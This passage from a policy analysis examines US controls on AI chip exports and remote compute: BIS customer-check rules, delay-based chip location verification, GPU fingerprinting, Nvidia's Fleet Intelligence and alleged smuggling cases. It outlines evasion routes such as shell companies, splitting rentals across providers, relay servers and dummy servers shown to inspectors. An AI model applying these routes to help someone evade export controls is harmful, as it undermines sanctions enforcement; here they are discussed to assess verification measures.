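Exporters need a licence only if they have "knowledge" of the prohibited use, which in export law includes being aware that the use is highly probable. BIS also requires them to obtain, and be able to produce, information about the foreign data centre's own customer checks, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. Exporters must also tell the recipient that a later change of use would need a licence.

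This question about owners is broader than the licence test. A Singaporean company with a large Chinese minority shareholder might have no ultimate parent in China, but the checks should still reveal the shareholding. The exporter then has to decide whether the shareholder really controls the company. Holland & Knight think BIS may be broadening "ultimate parent" to cover control as well as ownership, in which case some of these cases would require a licence. BIS has suspended a separate rule, which would extend controls on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

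The checks also have to go beyond the direct customer. BIS interprets the phrase "for an entity" to cover a data centre whose customer is outside the restricted countries but trains models for a Chinese company or supplies them to one. A start-up in Jakarta that rents 1,000 H100s and sells the finished model to a company in Shenzhen would fall under the rule if the exporter had reason to know about the sale. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers the right to ask for this much information.

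A data centre can decline to answer, and the law firms describe the consequences differently. WilmerHale and Holland & Knight say that BIS then presumes the exporter knows of a prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a refusal, or an inability to answer, as a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve. Either way, an exporter that ships without an answer takes a serious legal risk. I think this is the most useful part of the rule, because it gives the data centre a reason to answer, and only the data centre knows who its customers are. BIS has few other ways to make a foreign operator disclose this.

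BIS had tried customer checks on a smaller scale. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in January 2026, made checks against unauthorised remote access a condition for licensing certain chip sales to China.

### The 90 days, and the years before

Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that keep serving them without one "face future export restrictions". For an operator outside American jurisdiction, the main threat is therefore that it will get no more chips, which matters much more to a company that is expanding than to one that already has all the chips it needs. BIS will decide applications case by case and has not promised to approve or refuse any type of customer.

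Parts of the transition are unclear. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which prohibition the licence would lift for an existing operator, and that it does not expressly define "significant" computing power for this purpose, though the term seems to mean the 12 million TPP limit.

BIS also says that exporting chips for a Chinese company's majority use has been illegal since 2023, and that violators should report themselves. This surprised an industry that had relied on the earlier advice about cloud services. As recently as May 2026, BIS (2026) had told bona fide data centre operators that they need not stop their existing use of chips. Morrison Foerster call the claims about past deployments "contestable". Self-reporting could give BIS its first systematic information on who rented which chips, but an operator that expects to win in court has little reason to report itself.

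The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the additional authority, and the law firm WilmerHale doubts that existing law covers everything in the rule. The weakest part is probably the duty the rule places on a foreign operator that ships nothing and only changes its customers. If a court struck down that duty, BIS could still refuse to license new chips for the same data centre.

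### Supporters, critics and early compliance

Supporters regard the rule as overdue. BIS (2026) says it will stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomes the end of a loophole that he says China had exploited for years (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). If the United States will not sell a company 10,000 chips because of what it might train on them, it makes little sense to let it rent the same chips abroad.

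Most of the published criticism comes from law firms that advise the industry, and these firms have an interest in finding the rule difficult. Their main complaints are the low limit, the vague definition of linked data centres and the cost of investigating customers' customers. One firm, Holland & Knight, expects a significant burden for everyone from chip designers to cloud providers. It is also unclear how willingly BIS will administer the rule, since, according to its own announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

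Nobody can yet say how well companies comply. The first serious test comes in February 2027, when existing operators must have a licence, drop customers or risk being caught without one. Even then, the number of licence applications will be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean either that operators ended their Chinese contracts or that they hid them.

Host countries may be able to help. Malaysia, which already requires permits for exports of American AI chips, plans to require disclosure of chip imports and power use. BIS could compare the import figures with its own licences and exporters' reports, and start by investigating chips that appear in only one set of figures. Power use is a cruder check. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 760 chips need roughly 1 megawatt before cooling. That is 1 per cent of the load of a 100-megawatt data centre, far too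 little to reveal a Chinese customer at the limit. Power figures could still expose a site that has many more chips than it declared.

### What a provider can and cannot find out

A customer's identity is the easiest thing to establish. A cloud company can ask for registration documents, check them against public registers and see which bank account pays the bills. It can usually trace ownership through a few layers of companies if the registers are accurate. Its billing records show how many chip-hours the customer used. This is all BIS needs when the customer cooperates, and most large companies will, because they have other business in America to lose.

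It is much harder for a provider to check what a customer uses the chips for. The provider can see that a customer has used 2,000 chips for a month, but usually not what they computed, and many customers encrypt their data or insist on confidentiality. It could try to infer the type of work from power draw and network traffic, though these methods are still immature. The exemption for recommender systems is therefore a weak point, because modern recommenders can run on the same chips as language models and use similar software. The provider has little more than the customer's word that it runs only recommenders.

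Shell companies are the obvious way for a business to evade customer checks. A Chinese developer can have a local partner set up a company in Kuala Lumpur with local directors and a plausible business plan. If a private agreement hides the real owner, no register will show who it is. A careful provider might notice that a company with four employees has ordered 3,000 chips, or that its engineers always log in from Shanghai, although they can hide their location by using a relay server elsewhere. Banks have decades of experience with such checks and still miss a good deal of money laundering. A neocloud, a young company whose main business is renting out AI chips, may have a small compliance department and a large loan to repay, so it has less reason to look closely.

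A state can supply a front company with genuine papers, real staff and a history, or buy the data centre through intermediaries. Customer checks are unlikely to catch this unless intelligence agencies already know about the front. In those cases, BIS can inform a supplier that a particular customer or destination requires a licence. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Customer checks also can't show whether someone has moved the chips, so detecting that requires tools such as Nvidia's location software.

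Customers can also avoid the limit without false papers. A Chinese company that wanted 10,000 H100s could rent about 714 from each of 14 unconnected providers. Each rental would be below 12 million TPP, and no provider would need a licence if each had plenty of other customers and no other restricted ones. This would work well for running finished models or generating training data, because the sites would hardly need to communicate. A single training run would be slower and more awkward, and would arguably turn the sites into linked data centres, but the operators might never know if the customer's own software linked them.

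A register shared by all providers would reveal such a pattern. Providers would report every rental above, say, 100 chips to one agency, along with the customer's verified ultimate parent, and the agency would add up the rentals for each parent. Like a registry of chip owners, this needs no new science. But cloud companies do not want competitors to learn who their customers are, and a Malaysian or Brazilian operator may be unwilling or legally unable to give such data to the US government. On the readiness scale, customer checks for rented compute are in force, while data sharing between providers is still at the design stage. The checks should work well against cooperative operators and moderately well against commercial evaders.

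## How signal delays and chip fingerprints can show where a chip is

Customer checks establish who buys or rents a chip, but a chip sold lawfully to a company in Malaysia could be in Shenzhen a month later. Delay-based location verification is meant to expose such moves. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a message over the internet and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that whatever sent it is nearby.

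### From reply time to distance

The message is a challenge, a random number that the landmark has never used before. The chip signs it with its secret attestation key, and the landmark checks the signature. Nobody can have recorded the right answer earlier, because nobody knew the number. The signal has to reach the chip and come back within the measured time, so

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

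In optical fibre, light covers about 200,000 km per second, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If a landmark in Singapore receives a correct reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most

200,000 km/s × 0.002 s ÷ 2 = 200 km

away. Radio signals travel at nearly the full speed of light, 300,000 km per second, which would allow 300 km. Mainland China is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so both limits rule it out. Neither rules out Malaysia or Indonesia, since parts of both are within sight of Singapore.

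That is often enough for export controls. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes finding a chip anywhere in the world from the easier task of showing that it is not in a restricted country. The farther away the restricted country is, the easier this task becomes. The table assumes that the landmark is in the same city as the chip. To rule out the restricted place, a reply must arrive in less than the time shown.

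| Chip and landmark | Restricted place | Distance | Time limit at fibre speed | Time limit at light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Mainland China | About 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao, China | About 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdańsk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | About 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

A regulator has to decide what signal speed to assume when converting a delay into a maximum distance. The speed of light in a vacuum gives a limit that nobody can beat, but using it means that more chips can't be verified even though they are where they should be. After experimenting with real reply times, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of all cases. The speed of light in fibre gives a tighter limit but relies on the signal having travelled through fibre.

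With several landmarks, each reply puts the chip inside a circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Researchers often shrink the circles by calibration. Landmarks at known positions send messages to each other to measure how far signals usually travel in a given time on the local networks. An unsigned design paper with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes a calibration curve that covers about 95 per cent of these observations. Calibration makes the estimates more precise, but the chip is no longer guaranteed to be inside every circle. If each of 20 circles had an independent 5 per cent chance of being too small, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one was. The software therefore has to tolerate a few results that are inconsistent with the rest. Calibration also assumes that signals take ordinary internet routes,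 whereas the light-speed limit holds for any connection.

### Why a slow reply proves nothing

Internet traffic follows routes agreed between network companies, which are often far from the shortest. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 km away, that travelled 11,050 km via Stockholm and Munich. Congestion adds more delay, and an operator can add as much as it likes. If the Singapore landmark gets its reply after 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in the next street or up to 3,000 km away at fibre speed, a range that includes parts of southern China.

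Landmarks can reduce the accidental delays by sending many challenges and keeping only the fastest reply. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests sending about 20 in a row and flagging a chip only if suspicious readings continue for hours or days. O'Gara and colleagues mention a stricter policy, under which the regulator assumes a chip is in a restricted country whenever the measurements cannot rule it out. That would put every badly connected data centre under suspicion. It makes more sense to treat a slow reply as a reason to ask the operator for other evidence.

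The better remedy is to put landmarks closer to the chips. If the closest landmark is 1,000 km away, a round trip through fibre takes at least 10 milliseconds, so the upper limit on the chip's distance can't fall below 1,000 km, however good the connection is. Landmarks should therefore be near the main data-centre hubs and sensitive borders. Chip makers could easily afford this. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) adds a further cost of up to $1 million for new firmware. The summary of the 2024 IAPS report gave a much lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up a software-only scheme and run it for several years, presumably with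 far fewer landmarks.

Operators may not want to reveal even the rough location of their chips to a landmark. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a way to limit what they reveal. A secure processor attached to the chip contacts the landmark, calculates its distance from it and reports only that it is in a permitted area. This requires much more than a key that signs a number, because the verifier must be able to trust the processor to do the calculation correctly.

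### Why not GPS?

Satellite receivers are accurate to within a few metres under an open sky, but the signals do not reliably reach equipment inside a data centre. Each chip or server would also need a receiver and an antenna. More fundamentally, the person under suspicion would own the receiver and could feed it fake signals. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and IAPS cites researchers who faked them with a device costing about $200.

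Europe's Galileo satellites offer a service that authenticates their signals. O'Gara and colleagues think such services could help near borders, where signal delays are too imprecise. Operators would have to install antennas, and might also need a secure clock near the chip to prevent anyone from passing off an old recorded signal as a new one. This might be worth the effort for a data centre in Gdańsk, which is close to Russia, but it would add little in Singapore, where signal delays from an ordinary landmark can already show that a chip is not in China.

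### Tying the reply to one chip

The distance limit applies to whichever device answered the challenge. If another machine could answer for the chip, that machine could stay in Singapore after the chip had left. The verifier therefore has to tie each reply to one physical chip.

Existing chips can sign replies with their stored attestation key, so adding location checks takes new software but no new hardware. But Nvidia did not design the key's protection to withstand advanced physical attacks. The chip itself must also produce the reply that the landmark times. AI chips usually cannot run the exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the server relays the messages. If the chip signed once and the processor then answered a series of timed pings, the timings would put an upper limit on the processor's distance from the landmark, but not a firm one on the chip's.

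A chip's fingerprint could replace the key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model, so a signal may reach a certain circuit slightly sooner on one chip than on another. A program can measure the pattern of these differences, which serves as the fingerprint. An attacker would then have no stored secret to extract, but might still learn to imitate the pattern.

### The H100 prototype

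The stored-key version has run on an H100, but its developers' results are hard to find. Transformer reports that the demonstration used Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's computers, so it needed no specially built landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". *The Chip Security Act*, a CAIS Action Fund page advocating a bill that would make location checks compulsory, says the method is accurate to about 50 miles (80 km). None of these sources gives the number of chips tested, the number of landmarks or the size of the errors, so the demonstration is poor evidence of accuracy, though it is good evidence that the parts work together.

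Research on ordinary computers gives firmer figures. According to the unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Kohls and Diaz achieved a median error below 100 km in Europe in 2022 using 80 landmarks, and Sheng and colleagues reached similar precision in the United States in 2024 using 450. Half of the errors are larger than the median, and those are the ones that would send an inspector to the wrong data centre. Europe and the United States also have dense, well-connected networks, while less is known about how delay relates to distance in several of the countries that most worry export-control officials.

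### Fingerprints on 24 chips

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested fingerprints on 24 rented H200s, which are Nvidia chips newer than the H100. Their program makes the chip's processing units race repeatedly to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. That order depends partly on the individual chip. A number called a seed determines which parts of the program take part in each race and how long they wait before starting, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would record the fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip, and a landmark would later request one of those fingerprints.

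Tee and Happel ran two seeds ten times on each chip, 480 runs in all. They used eight of the ten runs as a reference and tried to match the other two to the right chip. This worked 98.8 per cent of the time with a single run, and every time when they used the better of two runs. But the sample was small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the second result extends down to 98.5 per cent. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, an error rate of 1.5 per cent would mean 1,500 wrong results in every round of checks. More runs per check would probably lower the error rate.

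The experiment did not measure location, and adding that measurement will be difficult because each run took about 2.9 seconds. The landmark would have to subtract the expected running time from the total delay. If the running time varied by 1 per cent, or 29 milliseconds, the distance would be off by 2,900 km at fibre speed, which is more than the distance from Singapore to China. Tee and Happel recognise that the running time must be consistent and that nobody must be able to make the program finish sooner than expected.

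Registration could be slow too. A landmark cannot use a seed twice, because somebody might have kept the first answer. One check a day for five years would use 1,825 seeds per chip. With eight reference runs for each seed, as in the experiment, registering a single chip would take almost 12 hours. Less frequent checks or a faster program would shorten this. It is also unknown whether the fingerprints change when a chip gets older or hotter, or after it is shipped to another country.

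### Locating a V100 and a B200

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested both fingerprints and location, though not in a single reply. They took the position of a customer who rents a chip and wants to check the provider's claims about it. Their program times how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the chip's memory. On an RTX 5090, a consumer chip, this timing pattern barely changed during six hours at full load. The program also distinguished the RTX 5090 perfectly from an RTX PRO 6000, but the two models have different numbers of processing units. Distinguishing two chips of the same model is harder, and for that Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research.

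The first attempt to locate a chip gave poor results. The chip was supposed to be in Sofia, but only 30 of 48 landmarks replied. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the test accepted Reykjavik as another possible location. The next attempt used many more landmarks from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices with published coordinates.

| Chip | Landmarks | Radius of the smallest circle | Result | False locations rejected |
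|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (an older data-centre chip) | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the declared site | 11 of 11 |
| B200 (a recent data-centre chip) | 169, one discarded | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |

The B200 result was more precise mainly because a landmark happened to be nearer. The fastest reply took 0.79 milliseconds, which at fibre speed gives the 79 km in the table. The discarded landmark's reply time was physically impossible for its registered position, probably because the position was wrong. One bad landmark among 169 did no harm here, but a network of five or ten would have few others to check it against.

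These figures measure the distance to a server. The B200's server did not respond to ordinary pings, so the landmarks timed its response on an open network port, and the AI chip took no part in that response. Alpay and Alpay combine the timing data and the chip's fingerprint in one certificate, which shows whether anybody has altered either of them since. The certificate doesn't prove that the chip and the port were in the same place. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents another machine from answering for the chip, but this holds only if the chip has to produce the fingerprint within the timed reply. Tee and Happel propose requiring this but have not yet tried it with a landmark.

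### Chips that do not answer

A chip replies only when it is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method therefore reveals little between export and installation, and Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit. The first sign that a chip has been diverted would probably be its failure to reply. Noticing this requires a registry of where each chip should be and when it should start replying.

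Many chips that do not respond would have an innocent explanation, such as having failed or being kept in a storeroom as spares. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data-centre chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year, which would be about 450 chips a year in a fleet of 100,000. Some data centres also disconnect from the internet for security, so they could not take part. Location checks can reduce the number of chips that need an inspection, but somebody still has to look for those that do.

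Relaying a message does not make a distant chip look near if the chip itself has to answer, because every detour adds delay and makes the chip look further away. Relays become a problem when a different machine can answer in the chip's place, for example with an extracted key. The landmarks also need protection, since a landmark with a false clock reports false distances. Some protocols tolerate a minority of compromised landmarks, which is another reason to have more landmarks than the geometry requires.

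### Readiness by adversary

Delay-based verification is at the pilot stage for cooperative operators. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes optional Nvidia software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays to Nvidia's servers. An operator who installs it voluntarily has no reason to fake the result, so the security of the key hardly matters. Rough accuracy is enough to catch an honest mistake, such as a shipment to the wrong site.

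The method is still a prototype for use against smugglers. IAPS expects location checks and a chip registry together to make large-scale evasion impractical for most non-state adversaries. This is plausible, because a smuggler with 5,000 chips would have to fake the location of every one, month after month, but it remains a judgement because no published test has included anyone trying to cheat. Avellar and Grunewald think the method could be in place within about a year and rate its effectiveness as high, while Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years and call its precision relatively low. The shorter estimate seems realistic for software on existing chips, but it would be too short for chips with better-protected keys.

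Verifying where chips are when a government wants to hide them remains an open research problem. Governments are bound by the physical limit on distance too, but they can study the chips' keys and fingerprints in their own laboratories, and nobody has shown that either would withstand this. A government also controls the networks around its data centres and can refuse to connect them. A treaty could require regular replies and treat a failure to reply as a violation, but inspectors would still need a way to find the chips that don't reply.

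### Tests that nobody has published

The most important unknown is the error rate in a large fleet. If a weekly check wrongly flagged one chip in 1,000, a million chips would produce 1,000 false alarms a week, probably far more than BIS could investigate. CAIS Action Fund reports that trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before any law requires it. The Fund objects that this demand is circular, because only deployment could provide such evidence.

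A moderate-sized trial would answer most of the question. Its organisers could track several thousand chips at known sites in, say, Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf for six months and count how often the check wrongly fails chips that are where they should be. They could also move some chips without telling the landmark operators and count how many moves go undetected. Fingerprints need a separate trial with thousands of chips of one model, tested before and after shipping and at different temperatures. It should record how long each test takes as well as whether the fingerprint matches. An independent team should then try to defeat the complete system, with physical access to the chips and a budget similar to a smuggler's.

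## Location checks in use: Nvidia's software, inspections and the Chip Security Act

Nobody has published such a trial, but location checks are already becoming a requirement. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States will have to run Fleet Intelligence, its chip-tracking software. A few days later, congressional leaders agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would legally require location or inventory checks for exported AI chips.

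### What Fleet Intelligence records

Fleet Intelligence is mainly a maintenance tool. The operator installs a small program, called the agent, on each server that contains Nvidia chips and registers the server with an access code. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the server then appears in an online dashboard within about five minutes. The agent sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the dashboard shows the operator which chips are overheating, failing or idle.

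The inventory is the useful part for export control. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent collects, including each chip's serial number, the server's name, its private and public internet addresses, and its driver and firmware versions. The agent also streams measurements such as power draw, temperature and the share of time that the circuits for AI arithmetic are busy. Nvidia keeps the data for 365 days unless the operator chooses another period.

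A serial number in a message proves little, since anyone can type one. In a May 2026 post for developers, Nvidia describes a stronger check, a form of attestation in which an Nvidia server compares the chip's signed record with expected values. The check runs once a day or on demand, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two newest generations. Chips from the older Hopper generation, such as the H100 and H200, can join Fleet Intelligence without this check, although the H100 has its own attestation features.

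For a Hopper chip, the inventory depends on a software agent on the operator's own server. Nvidia published the agent's code so that customers can see what it collects, but a dishonest operator could presumably alter a copy so that it keeps reporting chips that have left the building.

### How a location gets onto the dashboard

The dashboard groups servers into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country. The operator creates these zones and assigns servers to them, so a server's zone is only the operator's claim about where it is. A server's public internet address is slightly better evidence of its location, but the server's traffic can go through a relay in another country. Nvidia's list of collected data includes no coordinates or delay measurements.

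Press reports describe a more ambitious system that uses signal delays to estimate a chip's location. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reports that the system is about as accurate as locating the chip by its internet address. The Decoder, citing the same Reuters report, says the system indicates which country the chip is in.

Both accounts may be correct. Nvidia's servers could time their own exchanges with the agent, in which case the data the agent collects would not include the delays. The delay feature could also be separate from the software that most customers have now, since Avellar and Grunewald write that it will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. If Nvidia times only the agent, the result locates the server running the agent, but not necessarily the chip.

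The daily integrity check cannot fill this gap. A Blackwell chip in Shenzhen could sign a valid report, and a relay in Malaysia could forward it from a Malaysian address. Nvidia could detect the relay only if it required the signed reply within a few milliseconds, and it has not said that it does.

It is also not entirely clear who sees the location. The operator has the dashboard, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. American officials would use the tool during audits. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that customers use it to show BIS where their equipment is, while TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia verifies the location and BIS inspects.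 Neither article describes a live feed to BIS.

### From option to condition of sale

When Nvidia previewed the software in December 2025, it stressed that installation was optional and that the tool could only read data. It also said its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. This reassured customers but limited what the tool could do about smuggling. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that operators could decline to take part.

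Nvidia made the software generally available for free in May 2026, after trials with cloud companies including Lambda and IREN. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that by early November cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, which Nvidia can withhold from applicants that do not enrol. Nvidia did not say whether existing partners also had to enrol.

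The announcement of 30 November extended the requirement to neoclouds everywhere outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also continue to visit customers after delivery to check that its products are still where they should be. Nvidia was under pressure at the time because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to testify in Congress about export compliance.

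Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, how it will determine locations during audits or what happens to a company that refuses, though it could stop supplying that company. Nvidia has not published error rates for the location estimates, and no outside team has reported testing them.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The company did not give the total number in use, but its own cloud fleet has hundreds of thousands and a single training cluster can contain 100,000, so the software must cover a small share of the chips worldwide. The figure also doesn't show how many of the monitored chips are in places where smuggling is likely.

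Coverage will rise as neoclouds enrol, but many buyers are not neoclouds. Avellar and Grunewald report that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, and others from a large number of small resellers supplied by a few distributors. Nvidia has the least influence over sales through these small resellers. A shell company that tells a reseller it wants servers for its own research would not have to install anything under the announced rule.

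On the readiness scale, inventory reporting through Fleet Intelligence is in force for new partners in Southeast Asia because a supplier requires it. It remains a pilot for other foreign neoclouds until the requirement starts for them. The location estimate is a pilot everywhere.

### How much smuggling is there?

Published figures for smuggling differ greatly, mainly because they measure different things. The smallest comes from the nonprofit C4ADS, which examined transactions between 2022 and 2025. Tom's Hardware summarises its findings. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes an American indictment that gives larger figures.

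| Figure | What it covers | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| $13.4 million | Chips that C4ADS found moving through regional trade routes | Individual transactions, so a minimum |
| About $510 million | Servers diverted to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025 | Prosecutors' allegation |
| About $2.5 billion | All servers that the same intermediary bought in 2024 and 2025 | Prosecutors' allegation, and not all of them went to China |
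| "Billions of dollars" | All restricted chips that reached Chinese buyers through third parties | The belief of unnamed authorities, with no published method |

None of these figures is a full estimate of the total. Trade records miss whatever smugglers kept out of them, and an indictment covers only people investigators caught. The $510 million still shows how much could allegedly go missing through one channel in a few weeks. Assuming a round $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server, that sum would buy about 12,750 chips. If they were H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 5 × 10^18 operations per second and pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

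The chips that C4ADS traced were A100s, H100s and models built on the AD102 processor. None of them belongs to the two generations on which Fleet Intelligence checks signed evidence. The software is therefore less useful for the chips that smugglers are known to have moved, though it will become more useful as they turn to newer ones.

Without a reliable total, it will also be hard to tell whether location checks work. If customs officers seize fewer chips in 2027, smugglers might have given up or found better routes.

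### The dummy servers

The same indictment describes the kind of deception that location checks have to detect. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The servers allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan, then to Southeast Asia, and on to China in unmarked boxes. Avellar and Grunewald write that the conspirators set up non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and the right serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. No court has ruled on these claims.

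If the allegations are true, an inspector who only counted boxes and read labels would have found nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the people who receive them against names submitted in advance, look for signs of tampering on the stickers and make sure the equipment works. The best check would be to switch on a chip and have it sign a random number, which cannot be faked with a sticker. Inspectors should disconnect the server from the network first, since otherwise the genuine chip could answer remotely from China.

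An inspector does not have to test every server. If a fraction f of the chips is missing or fake and the inspector tests n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one problem is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

The allegedly diverted servers were worth about a fifth of the intermediary's purchases. If a fifth of the chips at a site were fake, testing 14 of them would give an inspector a 96 per cent chance of exposing the fraud. If only 1 per cent were missing, the inspector would need to test about 300 for a 95 per cent chance. The inspector must choose the chips at random from a list that includes the missing ones.

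Fleet Intelligence might also have provided a warning, but only if the operator had enrolled the real servers before unplugging them. A fault could explain why a few servers suddenly stopped reporting, but it would be much harder to explain why half a billion dollars' worth did so within weeks.

### Megaspeed

The Singapore-based company Megaspeed International is a less clear test. C4ADS linked it to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases, according to Tom's Hardware, and American and Singaporean authorities have investigated it for more than a year over suspected diversion of chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang called Nvidia's dealings with the company "completely normal" and said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of Nvidia chips and "counted every one".

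The investigations have not publicly established what happened, so it is unclear what location checks would have caught. If chips went to China, regular signed replies or surprise inspections should have exposed at least a large diversion. A single count might have missed it unless inspectors recorded serial numbers or visited every site at once, because an operator with several sites could move the same chips from one to the next ahead of them.

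If the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies used them over the internet, every location check would have been accurate but found nothing wrong. Only checks on customers and owners could have revealed this use, and until BIS's November 2026 rule it was unclear when such rentals broke the law. Huang's statement, taken at face value, therefore answers only one of the two main suspicions. Nvidia also had an interest in the result, since it was checking its own customer.

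The Megaspeed case shows how much a landlord may know about a tenant's computing capacity. In April 2026, the landlord of Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia ended the contract and reallocated 68.4 megawatts of capacity. At about 1.25 kilowatts per H100 before cooling, that is enough for almost 55,000 chips. An inspector could count the serial numbers at each of a company's sites, compare the total with its purchases, and use the power contracts to check whether the buildings could run that many chips. When a contract that big ends, the tenant's chips have to be moved. Under current rules, nobody automatically tells BIS where they go, but a registry could require the new address before they leave.

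### Inspections, returns and a registry

Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways of checking a chip's location and think all of them could be in place within about a year. Their ratings are judgements, not test results. The last column shows the corresponding level on the readiness scale.

| Method | Effectiveness, per Avellar and Grunewald | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Forged papers | In force |
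| On-site inspection | High | Labour, and staged equipment | In force |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Faked video | Design |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Faked video | Design |
| Random requests to return chips | High | A diverted chip may come back in time | Design |
| Signal delays | High | Chips that are off or not connected | Pilot |

All six work better if somebody knows where each chip should be. BIS has export licences and shipping declarations, but these show what exporters sent, not what is in a building today. Most foreign buyers do not have to keep inventory logs for BIS. Data centres in its "validated end user" programme, which lets approved sites receive chips more easily, must keep these logs and report twice a year. BIS could extend this duty to other buyers and combine the reports in one registry of serial numbers and owners. The obstacle is mostly political,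 because BIS would need foreign governments and resellers to report chips that change hands abroad.

With a registry, BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check each chip and return it, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime. Inspectors would not have to travel, and the results would provide the missing measure of smuggling. If 50 of 1,000 randomly requested chips never arrived, owners would probably be unable to produce roughly 4 to 6 per cent of all registered chips, some for innocent reasons.

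The "high" rating for this method still seems generous. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a courier could bring back a single chip within the deadline. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established shipping company, but the courier could hand the chip to such a company after landing. Doing this for many chips at once would be harder, which is a reason to send requests in large batches.

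Video inspections are cheaper than visits in person but easier to fake, and software can now generate convincing live video. Avellar and Grunewald propose fixed cameras that sign their footage and film each other, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on another. Laser scanners could monitor the same area, as they do in some nuclear facilities, so a cheat would have to fool both systems. On a video tour, the auditor would tell staff without warning to open a certain server or hold up a code.

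Visits to registered data centres can establish that a listed chip is missing but not where it has gone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a similar problem in Iraq, where it inspected declared nuclear facilities but missed the country's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began to assess everything it knew about a country's nuclear activities together.

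Avellar and Grunewald call inspections costly and recommend them mainly for high-risk exports, but they give no price or staffing figure. BIS would need roughly 45 inspectors to visit 500 sites twice a year, if each visit takes two inspectors a week and each inspector works 45 weeks a year. That is not many people for a government, but BIS is a small agency with outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for all of BIS's work in fiscal 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still be too little.

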